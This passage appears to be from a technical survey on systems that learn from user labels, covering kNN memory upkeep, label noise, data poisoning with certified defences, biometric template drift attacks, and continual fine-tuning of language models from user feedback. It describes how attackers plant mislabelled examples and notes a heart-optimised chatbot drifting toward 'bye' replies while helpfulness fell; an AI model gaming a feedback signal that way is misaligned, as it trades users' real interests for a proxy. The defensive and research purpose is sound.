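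For the example's accuracy, p is its success rate and n is the number of predictions on its record. For the class, p is the share of all examples so far that belong to it and n is the number of examples so far. z comes from the normal distribution and depends on the confidence level. Aha and colleagues use 90% for accepting an example and 75% for dropping it, which give z = 1.645 and z = 1.150 for two-sided intervals. IB3 accepts an example if its accuracy interval is entirely above the class interval and drops it if its accuracy interval is entirely below. If the intervals overlap, IB3 defers the decision.

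Suppose an example has been right 9 times in 10, and its class makes up 30% of the 200 examples seen so far. For its accuracy, p = 0.9 and n = 10:

(0.9 + 0.135 ± 1.645 × √(0.009 + 0.0068)) / 1.271 = (1.035 ± 0.207) / 1.271

so the interval runs from 0.652 to 0.977. For the class, p = 0.3 and n = 200, which gives an interval from 0.250 to 0.356. Since 0.652 is greater than 0.356, IB3 accepts the example. If the class had made up 60% of the data, its interval would have reached 0.655, and the same record would have fallen just short.

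IB3 drops examples in the same way, using the lower confidence level. An example in the 30% class that was right once in 10 predictions has an upper limit of 0.259, just below the class's lower limit of 0.264, so IB3 removes it. If it had been right twice, it would have stayed in memory on trial. Aha and colleagues chose the lower level to remove even moderately poor examples. On one of their datasets, performance fell quickly when they raised the acceptance level to 95%, and slightly when they lowered it below 80%.

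Acceptance was also meant to be difficult, but it is easy for rare classes. One correct prediction out of one gives a lower limit of 0.27 on accuracy. For a class that makes up 10% of 200 examples, the upper limit on class frequency is 0.14, so a single correct prediction is enough for acceptance.

In the experiments, Aha and colleagues trained on 200 to 350 examples from each of six datasets and averaged the results over 50 runs:

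| Dataset | IB1 accuracy (stores 100%) | IB2 accuracy | IB2 share stored | IB3 accuracy | IB3 share stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional votes | 91.8% | 90.9% | 11.1% | 91.6% | 7.4% |
| Primary tumour | 34.7% | 32.9% | 71.3% | 38.6% | 16.4% |
| LED display | 70.5% | 62.4% | 41.5% | 71.7% | 28.7% |
| Waveform | 75.2% | 69.6% | 32.5% | 73.8% | 14.6% |
| Heart disease, Cleveland | 75.7% | 71.4% | 30.4% | 78.0% | 7.7% |
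| Heart disease, Hungary | 58.7% | 55.9% | 36.0% | 80.5% | 7.5% |

IB3 beat IB2 on all six datasets while storing fewer examples, and on four of them it also beat storing every example. The largest gain came on the Hungarian heart data, which Aha and colleagues describe as very noisy. But when Wilson and Martinez compared methods on 31 datasets, storing every example did better than IB3. It averaged 82.1% accuracy with k = 3, against 78.9% for IB3 with 16% of the examples and 76.6% for IB2 with 27%.

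Their own method, DROP3, reached 81.1% with about 14% of the examples. It applies a filter like Wilson's, then removes an example if doing so would not reduce the number of correct classifications among the training examples that rely on it as a neighbour. But DROP3 needs the full dataset to start from, so it is better suited to an occasional clean-up than to updating after every label. Saving space is a weaker reason to discard examples than it was in 1991, and the better reason to use a method like IB3 is now to keep bad examples out. Ten million embeddings of 768 four-byte numbers take up about 31 gigabytes, which fits in the working memory of a single server.

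IB3 assumes that later labels are mostly right and that whatever made one label wrong will not make neighbouring labels wrong in the same way. If so, a bad example soon builds up a bad record. In Aha and Kibler's simulation with 10% wrong labels, only 0.5% of the examples accepted by IB3's forerunner were wrong. But IB3 can't distinguish a mistake from a genuine exception, such as a rare kind of message.

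The trial period also slows learning, particularly with larger k, because few examples have been accepted early on and some of those are far from the input. In *A Study of Instance-Based Algorithms*, Aha's k-neighbour version fills the missing places with the nearest examples still on trial. The system can then answer sooner, but its answers depend partly on unproven labels.

### Choosing what to forget

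A label that was right when the system stored it can become wrong. *A Concept-Drift Perspective on Prototype Selection and Generation* (Kuncheva and Gunn) gives the example of a mail user who decides to buy a house and begins to welcome property adverts that he used to treat as spam, so the old examples now give the wrong answer. A system that runs indefinitely also has to limit how much it stores. *A Taxonomic Look at Instance-based Stream Classifiers* (Gunn, Arnaiz-González and Kuncheva, 2018) therefore argues that any method for unbounded streams needs a rule for removing examples as well as one for adding them.

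IB3 already has such a rule, since it stops using an outdated example once that example has failed often enough. Gunn and colleagues credit it as the first method of its kind that could handle changing data. It can be slow to drop outdated examples, though, because it counts an example's whole history. If an example belonged to a class that made up 30% of the data and had been right 90 times in 100, it would have to fail more than 100 times in a row before IB3 stopped using it.

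A fixed window is faster and simpler. The system keeps the most recent examples, say 1,000, and deletes the oldest whenever a new one arrives. It therefore discards every label after 1,000 further examples, whether the label is outdated, wrong or correct. This affects rare classes most. If a class makes up 0.1% of the data, a window of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. A fixed window treats age as the best guide to whether a label is wrong, which is reasonable for a phishing campaign that changes by the hour but not for a kind of fraud that appears twice a year.

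LWF (locally weighted forgetting) avoids part of this problem by removing an example only when newer ones have arrived in the same region, so a rare example can stay for years if nothing has replaced it. A related method, PECS (prediction error context switching), evaluates examples by their record, as IB3 does, but deactivates the poor ones instead of deleting them. The operator can then restore an example if an old pattern returns, but the memory keeps growing, so Gunn and colleagues don't count PECS as strictly a streaming method.

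An adaptive window grows while the error rate is steady, so the classifier benefits from more examples. When the error rate rises, the system treats this as a change in the data and deletes the oldest examples. But a sudden batch of wrong labels would also raise the measured error rate, and the system might then delete good examples and keep the bad batch. An adaptive window is safe only if the labels used to measure the error are more reliable than the examples it may delete.

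SAM-kNN (kNN with self-adjusting memory) keeps a short-term store of the latest examples, so that it can respond to sudden changes, and a long-term store, so that it can still recognise old patterns when they recur. To set the length of the short-term store, it calculates how many errors it would have made with the current length, half of it, a quarter and so on, and keeps the length with the fewest errors. Examples cut from the short-term store can move to the long-term store. When the long-term store is full, the algorithm replaces the examples of each class with a smaller number of cluster centres. For each answer, it uses the short-term store, the long-term store or both together, depending on which has been most accurate recently.

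When the two stores contradict each other, SAM-kNN favours the newer one. When an example arrives, the algorithm finds its k nearest neighbours in the short-term store and measures the distance to the farthest one with the same label. It then deletes any of the example's k nearest neighbours in the long-term store that lie within this distance but have a different label. It applies the same test to examples being moved into the long-term store. A single wrong label with no matching neighbour deletes nothing, but several recent labels that agree with each other can erase older ones that contradict them. This is right when the house-hunter changes his mind about property adverts. But if the recent labels are wrong in the same way, the algorithm deletes the correct examples that could have outvoted them.

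## What bad examples do to a nearest-neighbour memory

A mislabelled example in a nearest-neighbour memory affects only the inputs that have it among their k nearest neighbours, and it changes an answer only if the other neighbours don't outvote it. Accidental errors are often scattered, so correctly labelled examples nearby can outvote them. An attacker can cluster mislabelled examples around a target input so that they outvote the correct ones.

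### Random errors

Take an input whose nearest neighbours all have the same true label, and suppose that 20% of stored labels are wrong, each independently of the others. With k = 1, the answer is wrong 20% of the time. With k = 5, at least three of the five labels have to be wrong, and the probability of that is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

With k = 15, at least eight of the 15 labels have to be wrong for the vote to be wrong, and the error falls to 0.4%. If 40% of labels are wrong, voting helps much less, and k = 15 still gives the wrong answer 21% of the time.

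This works only if wrong labels are a minority around the input. In the earlier example of a new kind of spam that only 300 of 1,000 recipients reported, 70% of the labels near such a message are wrong. A single neighbour drawn from these messages gives the wrong answer 70% of the time, and a vote of 15 neighbours gives it 95% of the time. A larger k strengthens whichever label is more common locally, right or wrong. It also means that a new class needs more examples before it can win a vote.

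An operator can raise k as the memory grows. Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and So analysed this in *Consistency of the kn-nearest neighbor rule under adaptive sampling*, for a memory that stores every example. In each round, a process that knows all earlier inputs and labels chooses a new input, and the memory predicts one of two labels. The memory then receives the actual label, which is drawn at random with probabilities that depend only on the input. They prove that in the long run the memory's error rate is no higher than that of a predictor that knows these probabilities and always picks the more likely label.

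The proof requires k to grow faster than the logarithm of the number of examples n, so that random errors average out, but more slowly than n, so that the neighbours get closer to the input. The square root of n satisfies both conditions in an ordinary finite-dimensional space, and gives about 3,200 neighbours for ten million examples. The proof also requires that, whatever has happened so far, the probability that the process choosing the inputs puts the next one in a given region approaches zero as the region shrinks.

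Without this last condition, an adversary can make the memory fail without changing any labels. Suppose the label is 1 with probability 60% everywhere on a line, so the best prediction is always 1. The adversary places each new input a little to the right of the previous one if that was labelled 0, and a little to the left if it was labelled 1, halving the step each time. Every 0 then ends up to the left of the final point and every 1 to its right. The memory predicts 0 for new inputs on the left, and keeps doing so for a long time. But the fiftieth step is smaller than 10⁻¹⁵, and few real attackers could place an input that precisely.

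The theorem compares the memory with the best prediction of the recorded label, which may differ from the true label. If 70% of the copies of a spam message are recorded as good mail, the best prediction for that message is "good mail". The theorem does not cover an attacker who chooses labels.

### Planted examples and the margin rule

Suppose there are two classes and k is odd. Of an input's k neighbours, a vote for the right label and b for the wrong one. An attacker now inserts m wrongly labelled examples closer to the input than any of these. The memory still counts only k neighbours, so the m farthest ones drop out. If all of those had the right label, a − m right votes remain against b + m wrong ones, and the answer flips once

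b + m > a − m, or m > (a − b)/2

In the voucher example, "spam" led by two votes to one, so a single "not spam" click was enough to change the result. Overturning a unanimous vote of 15 neighbours takes eight planted examples, because eight is a majority of 15. This number doesn't depend on the size of the memory, so eight are enough whether it holds a thousand examples or ten million.

The attacker may need more than this minimum if some of the neighbours that drop out already had the wrong label. If the vote is 11 to 4 and the four wrong labels belong to the farthest neighbours, the attacker needs eight examples instead of four. But (k + 1)/2 nearby examples are always enough, because they form a majority on their own.

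The planted examples must also be close enough to the target to be counted in the vote. If eight of 15 votes go to planted examples, only seven are left for honest ones, so each planted example must be closer to the target than the eighth-nearest honest one. Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld (2023), in *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors*, call the area where a planted example can work the target's influencing region. More honest data shrinks this region, but only slightly when there are many dimensions. If examples fill a space of d dimensions evenly, storing ten times as many divides the distances between neighbours by 10^(1/d), which is 3.2 in two dimensions but only 1.02 in a hundred.

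An outsider normally can't write an embedding directly into the memory, but has to submit a real input for the embedding model to convert. This hardly hinders a spammer who wants to get their own message through. They can send it to eight accounts they control and report each copy as "not spam", and the next copy they send will have the same embedding as those eight. If the operator stores identical messages only once, the spammer has to vary the wording while keeping the embeddings close.

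Attacking someone else's message is harder. To block a particular invoice, the attacker has to guess its contents well enough to send similar messages and get them labelled "spam". The attack is harder still if the attacker can't choose the labels, because they need inputs that lie close to the target but really belong to the other class. Someone who wanted a bank's classifier to approve bad borrowers would have to take out loans similar to theirs and repay them.

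### How far a larger k helps

In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) measured how many bad examples it takes to flip a k-nearest-neighbour classifier's answer on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Their attacker knows which test image the classifier will see and can replace training examples specifically for that image. The average number of replacements needed to flip an answer grew almost in proportion to k, the number of neighbours the classifier uses. With a large k, accuracy stayed around 80% even when the attacker could replace 100 examples for each test image, but accuracy without an attack was slightly lower than with a small k.

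Deleting examples did much less damage than adding or replacing them, probably because when a correct neighbour is deleted, the next nearest example takes its place and usually has the same label.

Gao and colleagues also found that, for learning methods in general, a learner can still succeed against targeted attacks if the number of bad examples grows more slowly than the dataset. If the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, however small, success is impossible in general, even for a problem as simple as separating two classes with a flat boundary. When 0.1% of the examples are bad and the attacker has no particular target, a suitable method can keep its overall error low. But an attacker who knows the target in advance can push the error on such targets towards 100%.

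This matters for a memory that learns in use, because a spammer may well supply a steady share of all reports. Suppose the operator sets k to √n, and the attacker contributes 0.1% of the examples and can place them all near one target. Slightly more than √n/2 planted examples can overturn a vote that would otherwise be unanimous, so the attacker wins once the memory holds more than about 250,000 examples. The operator could prevent this by raising k in proportion to n, but then the neighbours would no longer get closer to the input as the memory grew, as the guarantee for random errors requires.

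### What an operator can prove

The margin rule also tells an operator which answers are safe. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, use it to derive a certificate, a proof that an answer can't change if at most a stated number of examples are bad. If the winning label has s₁ votes and the runner-up s₂, the answer survives any combination of up to

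⌈(s₁ − s₂)/2⌉ − 1

additions, deletions and modifications, where modifying an example counts once and the brackets mean rounding up. The formula holds for any number of classes, and a unanimous vote of 15 gets a certificate for seven bad examples. To make the proof work, the system has to break ties by a fixed rule instead of at random. It needs nothing else beyond the votes it has already counted.

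The certificate also applies when the memory may already contain bad examples, which is the usual situation for an operator. If at most seven stored examples are bad, a unanimous answer is the same one the clean memory would have given. That answer could still be wrong, since a clean memory also makes mistakes. The operator also needs other evidence that there are no more than seven bad examples, because the certificate doesn't measure how many there are.

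Jia and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour methods on MNIST and on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a method provably still classifies correctly despite a given number of bad examples. They compared these methods with two other defences that rely on voting. Bagging trains many models on random samples of the data, and deep partition aggregation (DPA) trains one model on each of many separate parts. Changing one example can corrupt only one vote in a nearest-neighbour method, but two in DPA and often more in bagging.

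In one variant of nearest-neighbour memory, every stored example within a fixed distance votes. With 1,000 bad examples on MNIST, its certified accuracy was 22.9% higher than with bagging and 40.8% higher than with DPA. The variant allows a tighter proof that counts answers jointly, because an attacker with three bad examples may be able to flip either of two answers but not both. Counting jointly improved certified accuracy by 15.1%.

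Certified accuracy also depends on the quality of the embeddings. On CIFAR10, with 500 bad examples and ordinary kNN, it rose by 43.0% when the researchers replaced hand-designed image features with those of CLIP, a model pre-trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. If an embedding puts more examples of the right class around each input, the votes are less close and the certificates are larger. This assumes that nobody has poisoned CLIP.

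These certificates are for kNN with a very large neighbourhood. Its k of 5,000 is a twelfth of the MNIST training set and almost as many images as the set has of each digit. That suits ten classes of similar size, but it would be a poor choice for a mail filter that has to recognise a new kind of phishing from a few reports.

### When bad examples change k

The proof also assumes that k stays fixed. In practice, operators often try many values on their stored data and keep the one that gives the fewest errors. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, point out that bad examples can then change an answer without being near the input. If they shift the best value of k from 3 to 5, two more neighbours vote, which may change the answer.

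Li and colleagues therefore ask whether removing any set of up to n examples, and then choosing k again, would change the answer. Checking every set is rarely feasible. With 135 examples and n = 3 there are about 410,000 sets, and an exhaustive check did not finish within two hours for 14 of 15 test inputs. Their method starts with a quick check that can prove many answers safe. For the rest, it searches only the sets that might change the answer, until it finds one that does, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

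| Dataset | Training examples | n | Answers proved safe | Answers that a removal changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,617 | 16 | 80.0% | 19.0% |
| Human activity | 9,784 | 97 | 71.8% | 26.8% |
| Letters | 18,999 | 190 | 5.6% | 94.4% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 180 | 75.0% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR10 | 50,000 | 150 | 36.0% | 64.0% |

The letters data has 26 classes with about 730 examples each, so 190 bad examples equal a quarter of a class, which probably explains much of the poor result. On both MNIST and CIFAR10, n is 3% of a class, yet the method proved twice as many answers safe on MNIST, probably because neighbours agree more often on handwritten digits than on photographs.

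If removing examples changes an answer, the answer may still be correct and the examples may not be poisoned. The test shows only that the answer depends on few enough examples that an attacker could have decided it. The test took an average of 47 seconds per input on MNIST and 558 seconds on CIFAR10, so it suits periodic audits better than checking every answer. An operator who fixes k in advance, or chooses it using only trusted examples, can rely on the much faster vote count.

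### Attacking many inputs at once

An attacker can easily flip the answer to one known input by submitting copies of it. Flipping as many answers as possible with few planted examples is harder. Vartanian and colleagues prove that finding the best attack is NP-hard even with k = 1 and a single planted example, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. The planted example flips a target's answer if it falls inside a ball around that target, so the best place for it is where the most balls overlap. In many dimensions, finding that place is as hard as finding the largest group of mutual strangers in a social network.

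This is little protection, because an attacker does not need the best attack. Vartanian and colleagues also built a greedy method, which looks for the single example that flips the most targets, plants it, and repeats. If it finds the best example at every step, it flips at least 63% as many targets as the best possible attack when k = 1. The guarantee falls to about 8% when k = 15, because the 63% is divided by the number of copies a target may need.

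The researchers tested the greedy attack against 50 targets on a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier that stored either 10,000 MNIST images or 6,000 sensor recordings of human activities. On both datasets, ten planted examples flipped more than half of the targets, an average of more than two each. The attacker knew all the stored data and could choose any feature values, even ones that no real image or recording would produce. The researchers note that the attack can account for limits on the inputs, but they imposed none for their main results.

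Attacks also got easier as the number of dimensions rose. In small simulations with normally distributed data, one planted example flipped 27% of ten targets in two dimensions and all ten in 32 dimensions. Compressing the features is therefore worth trying as a defence, although it leaves most of the attack's effect in place. Reducing MNIST from 784 dimensions to 32 made the attack between 12% and 26% less effective, depending on the number of planted examples, and hardly changed accuracy. On the activity data, compression made the attack only 8% to 11% less effective and raised the classifier's error from 8.7% to 11.1%.

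An attacker might instead flip the labels of examples already in the memory. *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (Ihara Centurion, Chubarian and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm for two classes whose expected damage comes within εn wrong answers of the maximum, where n is the number of examples and ε is a chosen tolerance. Its running time grows in proportion to n, but doubly exponentially with the number of dimensions, d, and with k/ε. If the running time grew as 2 to the power 2ᵈ, five dimensions would mean a factor of about four billion. The algorithm is therefore impractical for embeddings with hundreds of dimensions, and attackers would have to use simpler methods.

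### How upkeep changes the share of errors

Condensing methods such as Hart's rule and IB2 store an example only when its label differs from the memory's prediction, so wrong labels can make up a far larger share of the stored examples than of the arriving ones. Suppose there are two classes, the memory predicts the true label 95% of the time, and 1,000 examples arrive, of which 100 have wrong labels. The prediction differs from about 95 of the 100 wrong labels and about 45 of the 900 right ones. The method stores these 140 examples, about 68% of which have wrong labels.

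For an error rate e among arrivals and an accuracy A, the share of wrong labels among newly stored examples is

eA / (eA + (1 − e)(1 − A))

With 10% wrong labels, this gives a wrong share of 31% when the memory is 80% accurate and 92% when it is 99% accurate. A more accurate memory stores a larger share of wrong examples because it discards nearly all the correct ones as unnecessary. The share does not keep rising, because the wrong examples reduce the memory's accuracy and it then stores more correct ones. The 28.3% of wrong labels in Aha and Kibler's simulation corresponds to an accuracy of about 78%.

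Condensing also leaves fewer correct examples to limit the damage from a bad one. Suppose 1,000 spam messages are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and a condensing rule keeps only the one at 0.5. With k = 1, a planted "not spam" example at 0.6 then causes everything above 0.55 to be classified as "not spam". If the memory had kept all 1,000 messages, the planted example would affect a strip of the line less than 0.001 wide. The condensed memory recovers only by misclassifying spam messages and then storing them with the correct label.

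Wilson's editing rule has the opposite effect on random errors, because it removes each example whose label differs from the majority label of its three nearest neighbours. If the same 1,000 arrivals are all stored, share one true label and have independent errors, there is a 2.8% chance that at least two of an example's three neighbours are mislabelled. Editing therefore removes about 97 of the 100 mislabelled examples and only 25 of the 900 correct ones, leaving 0.3% of the memory mislabelled.

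An attacker can get past editing by planting three copies of the same false example, since each copy has the other two among its three nearest neighbours. The copies can also make editing remove a correct example if they are its three nearest neighbours. Editing would keep the three copies but still remove the two receipts in the earlier example, which are correct but unusual.

IB3's trial period works well against scattered mistakes, but an attacker who plants an example can also supply the later labels that get it accepted. If the class the example is labelled with makes up 30% of 200 examples, IB3 accepts it after two later labels agree with it and none disagree. If that class makes up 60%, it needs six agreeing labels, again with none disagreeing.

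IB3 is less likely than editing to discard examples of new and rare classes. An example of a class that makes up 10% of the data would have to make about 16 wrong predictions in a row before IB3 dropped it. IB3 discards exceptions within a common class much more readily. Suppose 70% of mail is "not spam", and a user correctly gives that label to a genuine bank notice that looks like phishing. If the next labelled message nearby is phishing, the stored notice predicts the wrong label for it, and IB3 drops the notice after that one error.

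### Face templates that update on their own matches

Some face-recognition systems update the stored template of the owner's face with new images they accept as a match, so an attacker doesn't need to falsify any labels. In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2020) studied an attacker who can appear in front of the camera but can't access the stored data, and who doesn't know the owner's template or the system's exact threshold for a match.

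The attacker presents a series of altered faces that lead step by step from the owner's face to the attacker's. Each accepted face shifts what the system will accept next, until it accepts the attacker's face as well as the owner's. When the attacker knew which neural network computed the embeddings, the attack usually succeeded within about ten attempts. It succeeded much less often when the attacker had to prepare it on a different network.

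This can happen without a single obvious mismatch. Suppose the owner's face is at 0 on a line, the attacker's is at 1, and the system accepts and stores any face within 0.3 of one it already holds. The attacker presents faces at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the system then accepts the attacker's real face because it is 0.25 from the last one stored. The system would have rejected that face by a wide margin at the start.

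Averaging slows the attack. If the template is the mean of ten captures of the owner, a new face 0.3 away moves it by less than 0.03, and each further capture moves it less. The attacker would need nearly 100 accepted faces instead of three, even if the owner never used the device in between.

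## Updating by training the weights, and choosing between the two

In a nearest-neighbour memory, a bad example can change an answer only if it is among the stored examples nearest to the input. Training on a bad example can also change the answers to inputs that are nothing like it, because a gradient step changes weights that the model uses for many inputs.

### Why one example changes other answers

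Take a logistic model with two weights, both equal to 1, which gives an input (x₁, x₂) the label 1 with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

At (1, 1) this is 0.88. A user now wrongly labels that input 0. For this kind of model, the gradient is the prediction minus the label, times the input, which comes to (0.88, 0.88). One step of size 0.5 lowers both weights from 1 to 0.56, and the probabilities change as follows:

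| Input | Distance from the mislabelled input | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (−1, −1) | 2.8 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| (5, 0) | 4.1 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The weighted sum at another input changes in proportion to the dot product of the two inputs (the sum of their feature-by-feature products), so the effect doesn't fade with distance. The weighted sum falls five times as far at (5, 0) as at (1, 0), and doesn't change at (1, −1). At (−1, −1) it rises, so the label 0 makes the label 1 more likely there.

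Storing the same wrong label in a kNN memory would change only answers in which (1, 1) gets a vote.

Large networks behave in much the same way when the steps are small. If g is the gradient of the loss on the new example and g′ the gradient on an old one, a step of size η changes the loss on the old example by about

−η (g · g′)

Learning the new example improves the answer to the old one if the two gradients point in similar directions, and makes it worse if they point in opposite directions. Researchers call the second case interference. Generalisation depends on the same mechanism. If the label at (1, 1) had been correct, the change at (1, 0) might have improved the model's answer there, even though the model had seen no label for that point.

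### Forgetting, and the temporary drop after an update

Interference builds up when a model trains only on new data, because nothing in that data corrects the damage to old answers. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues measured this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), using a language model with 1.3 billion weights. They taught it 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, filling each training batch with paraphrases of a single fact. When they trained all the weights (full fine-tuning), the model's F1 score on a separate set of questions fell by 89%.

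Such narrow batches are a harsh test, but they are exactly the kind of data an operator has when he or she wants a model to learn from each user's message. The same problem arises more slowly in medical systems. A hospital that extends a skin-disease classifier to new diseases may have few images of the old ones left, and training on the new images alone makes the classifier worse at recognizing the old diseases.

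Some of the loss can be temporary. Accuracy on old data often drops sharply at the start of an update, as the weights move away from their earlier values, and then recovers as training continues. Researchers call this the stability gap. It does little harm if users keep using the old version until training finishes, but a system that answers users while it trains will give them worse answers during the drop. A memory has no such gap because inserting an example takes a single step.

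### Keeping old abilities

Replay works because the gradients of the old examples counteract harmful changes. In the logistic model, if the operator adds the gradient of one stored example at (1, 0) with the correct label 1, the probability there falls from 0.73 to 0.67 instead of 0.64, so the example prevents about a third of the drop. Lin and colleagues call replay popular and effective but wasteful, because the more a model has learned, the more examples must be replayed. Language models are also trained in several stages, and an operator who wants to preserve the results of each one needs suitable data for every stage.

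Another remedy is to penalise changes to the weights that mattered for earlier data. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), minimises

ℓ_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where ℓ_new is the loss on the new data, θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Fᵢ estimates how much the old answers depend on that weight. Suppose a weight was 0 and the new data's loss is (θ − 2)², so that the new data alone would move it to 2. The penalised loss is lowest at θ = 4/(2 + λF). If the old answers don't depend on the weight at all, it still moves to 2, but if λF is 38 it moves only to 0.1.

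This works best over the first few updates. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2022) explain in *Continual Learning with Bayesian Model based on a Fixed Pre-trained Feature Extractor* that each update makes more weights important, until few are free to change so the model can learn anything new.

Distillation constrains the model's answers instead of its weights. The old model acts as a teacher, and the loss penalizes differences between the new model's probabilities and the teacher's on the same inputs. The weights can then change a lot as long as the answers stay the same. The operator needs inputs on which to compare the two models, and Yang and colleagues point out that the comparison gets harder as classes accumulate. The stored examples of each old class become too few to represent it, and the old model's answers to new kinds of input contain little information about the old classes.

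An operator can also train only a small number of weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices for each large one, adding their product to it. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, thin matrices with a shorter side of 32 reduce the number of trained weights from 4.2 million to about 131,000. A model trained with LoRA tends to forget less than a fully fine-tuned one but also to learn less, and in the trivia experiment its F1 score still fell by 71%.

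Yang and colleagues froze the whole feature extractor, the part of a network that turns an image into an embedding. For each class, they stored only a summary of how each feature was distributed. With 2,048 features and two bell curves per feature, each class takes about 8,200 numbers. Adding new classes doesn't change the old summaries, so the number of rounds in which classes arrive doesn't matter. On skin-disease and natural images, this method did better than methods that kept some old images and continued training the network. It is closer to a memory than to training, and has a similar limit, since later data can't improve the features.

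### Sparse updates in language models

The method that Lin and colleagues propose keeps the new knowledge in weights but limits which weights change. They replaced one layer of the model with a table of a million trainable slots, of which the model reads only a few for each token. Even so, training every slot that a new fact used still caused severe forgetting, because some of those slots also served general purposes such as grammar. The researchers therefore scored each slot by

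(share of the batch's reads that went to the slot) × log((B + 1)/(b + 1))

where B is the number of batches in a sample of general text and b is the number of those batches that used the slot. Suppose B is 1,000. A slot that takes 2% of the reads but appears in every general batch scores zero. A slot that takes 0.6% and appears in only nine scores 0.028. For each fact, the researchers trained the 500 slots with the highest scores and froze everything else.

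The F1 score on the separate questions then fell by 11%, against 89% for full fine-tuning, and the model learned the new facts at least as well. Later work supports the finding about forgetting more clearly than the one about learning. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the method in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, using a smaller model and medical exam questions. Accuracy on the exam rose by 2.5 percentage points, and both measures of forgetting stayed within about a point of the original model. LoRA and full fine-tuning caused more forgetting but also raised exam accuracy more. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such slots to models trained without them and reports fast learning with little forgetting. In its tests, full fine-tuning taught the model little and badly damaged its mathematical reasoning. How much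 a model can learn from a sparse update seems to depend on the task.

### Self-distillation

Ordinary fine-tuning on a demonstration trains a model to reproduce it token by token, including wording the model would never have chosen. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the same model as both teacher and student, with the demonstration only in the teacher's prompt. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for that answer towards the teacher's. Because the student trains on text it wrote itself, which researchers call on-policy training, its weights should need to change less. The paper reports better results on new tasks and much less forgetting than with ordinary fine-tuning.

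*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that, on programming tasks, fine-tuning on answers the teacher had written in advance taught the model less and caused more forgetting than on-policy training did. But *iSDFT* (2026) cites later work in which on-policy self-distillation increased forgetting when a model went through further rounds of training.

The same idea lets a model learn from what users write next. A complaint or correction often helps a model repair its answer, and Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn that improvement into training. Their method needs no labels. It takes the conversation x, the answer y and the user's next message o, and gives each token yᵢ of the answer the score

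log [P(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / P(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)]

The numerator is the model's probability for the token when the prompt includes the user's later message, and the denominator is the probability without it. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or no. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of continuing after "YES" from 60% to 6%, the token that continues the sentence gets a score of −2.3. The "YES" itself may get a score near zero, whereas a thumbs-down would have applied to the whole answer.

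The researchers trained four models on 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B improved on every test, such as from 83.9% to 85.0% on following instructions. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, rose from 37.9% to 46.1% on a general test of answer quality but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard maths and coding problems. The other two models changed little. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the original answers, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model repeatedly learns from reactions to its own answers. The method also relies on the model to judge the user's message. If the model accepts a mistaken complaint, training will make that mistake part of its normal behaviour.

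### Reinforcement learning from user reactions

In the usual form of preference training, paid annotators compare two answers to the same question. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r, so that the probability of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the main model to write answers with higher scores. An operator who wants to learn from users has to replace the comparisons with user reactions, each of which usually concerns only one answer.

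In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would put a heart on a message. They used a million examples and treated every message without a heart as a negative one. Users gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand, so the researchers raised the share of hearts in the training data to 10% to give the model enough positive examples. The model's scores tracked real behaviour well, with a correlation of 0.95 between average score and change in the rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot.

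Meta then trained a language model with 70 billion weights. For each prompt the model wrote four answers, and training favoured the one with the highest score. A penalty kept the model close to its starting point. The score weighted the reward models for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and the heart model at 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in three versions. Meta compared these versions in an A/B test, which assigns users to versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each.

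| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is well supported, with a 95% interval from about 19% to 37%. The 9.7% gain is less certain, with an interval from under 1% to nearly 19%. Both gains are relative to a very low rate, since even the strongest version received a heart on only 0.128% of its messages.

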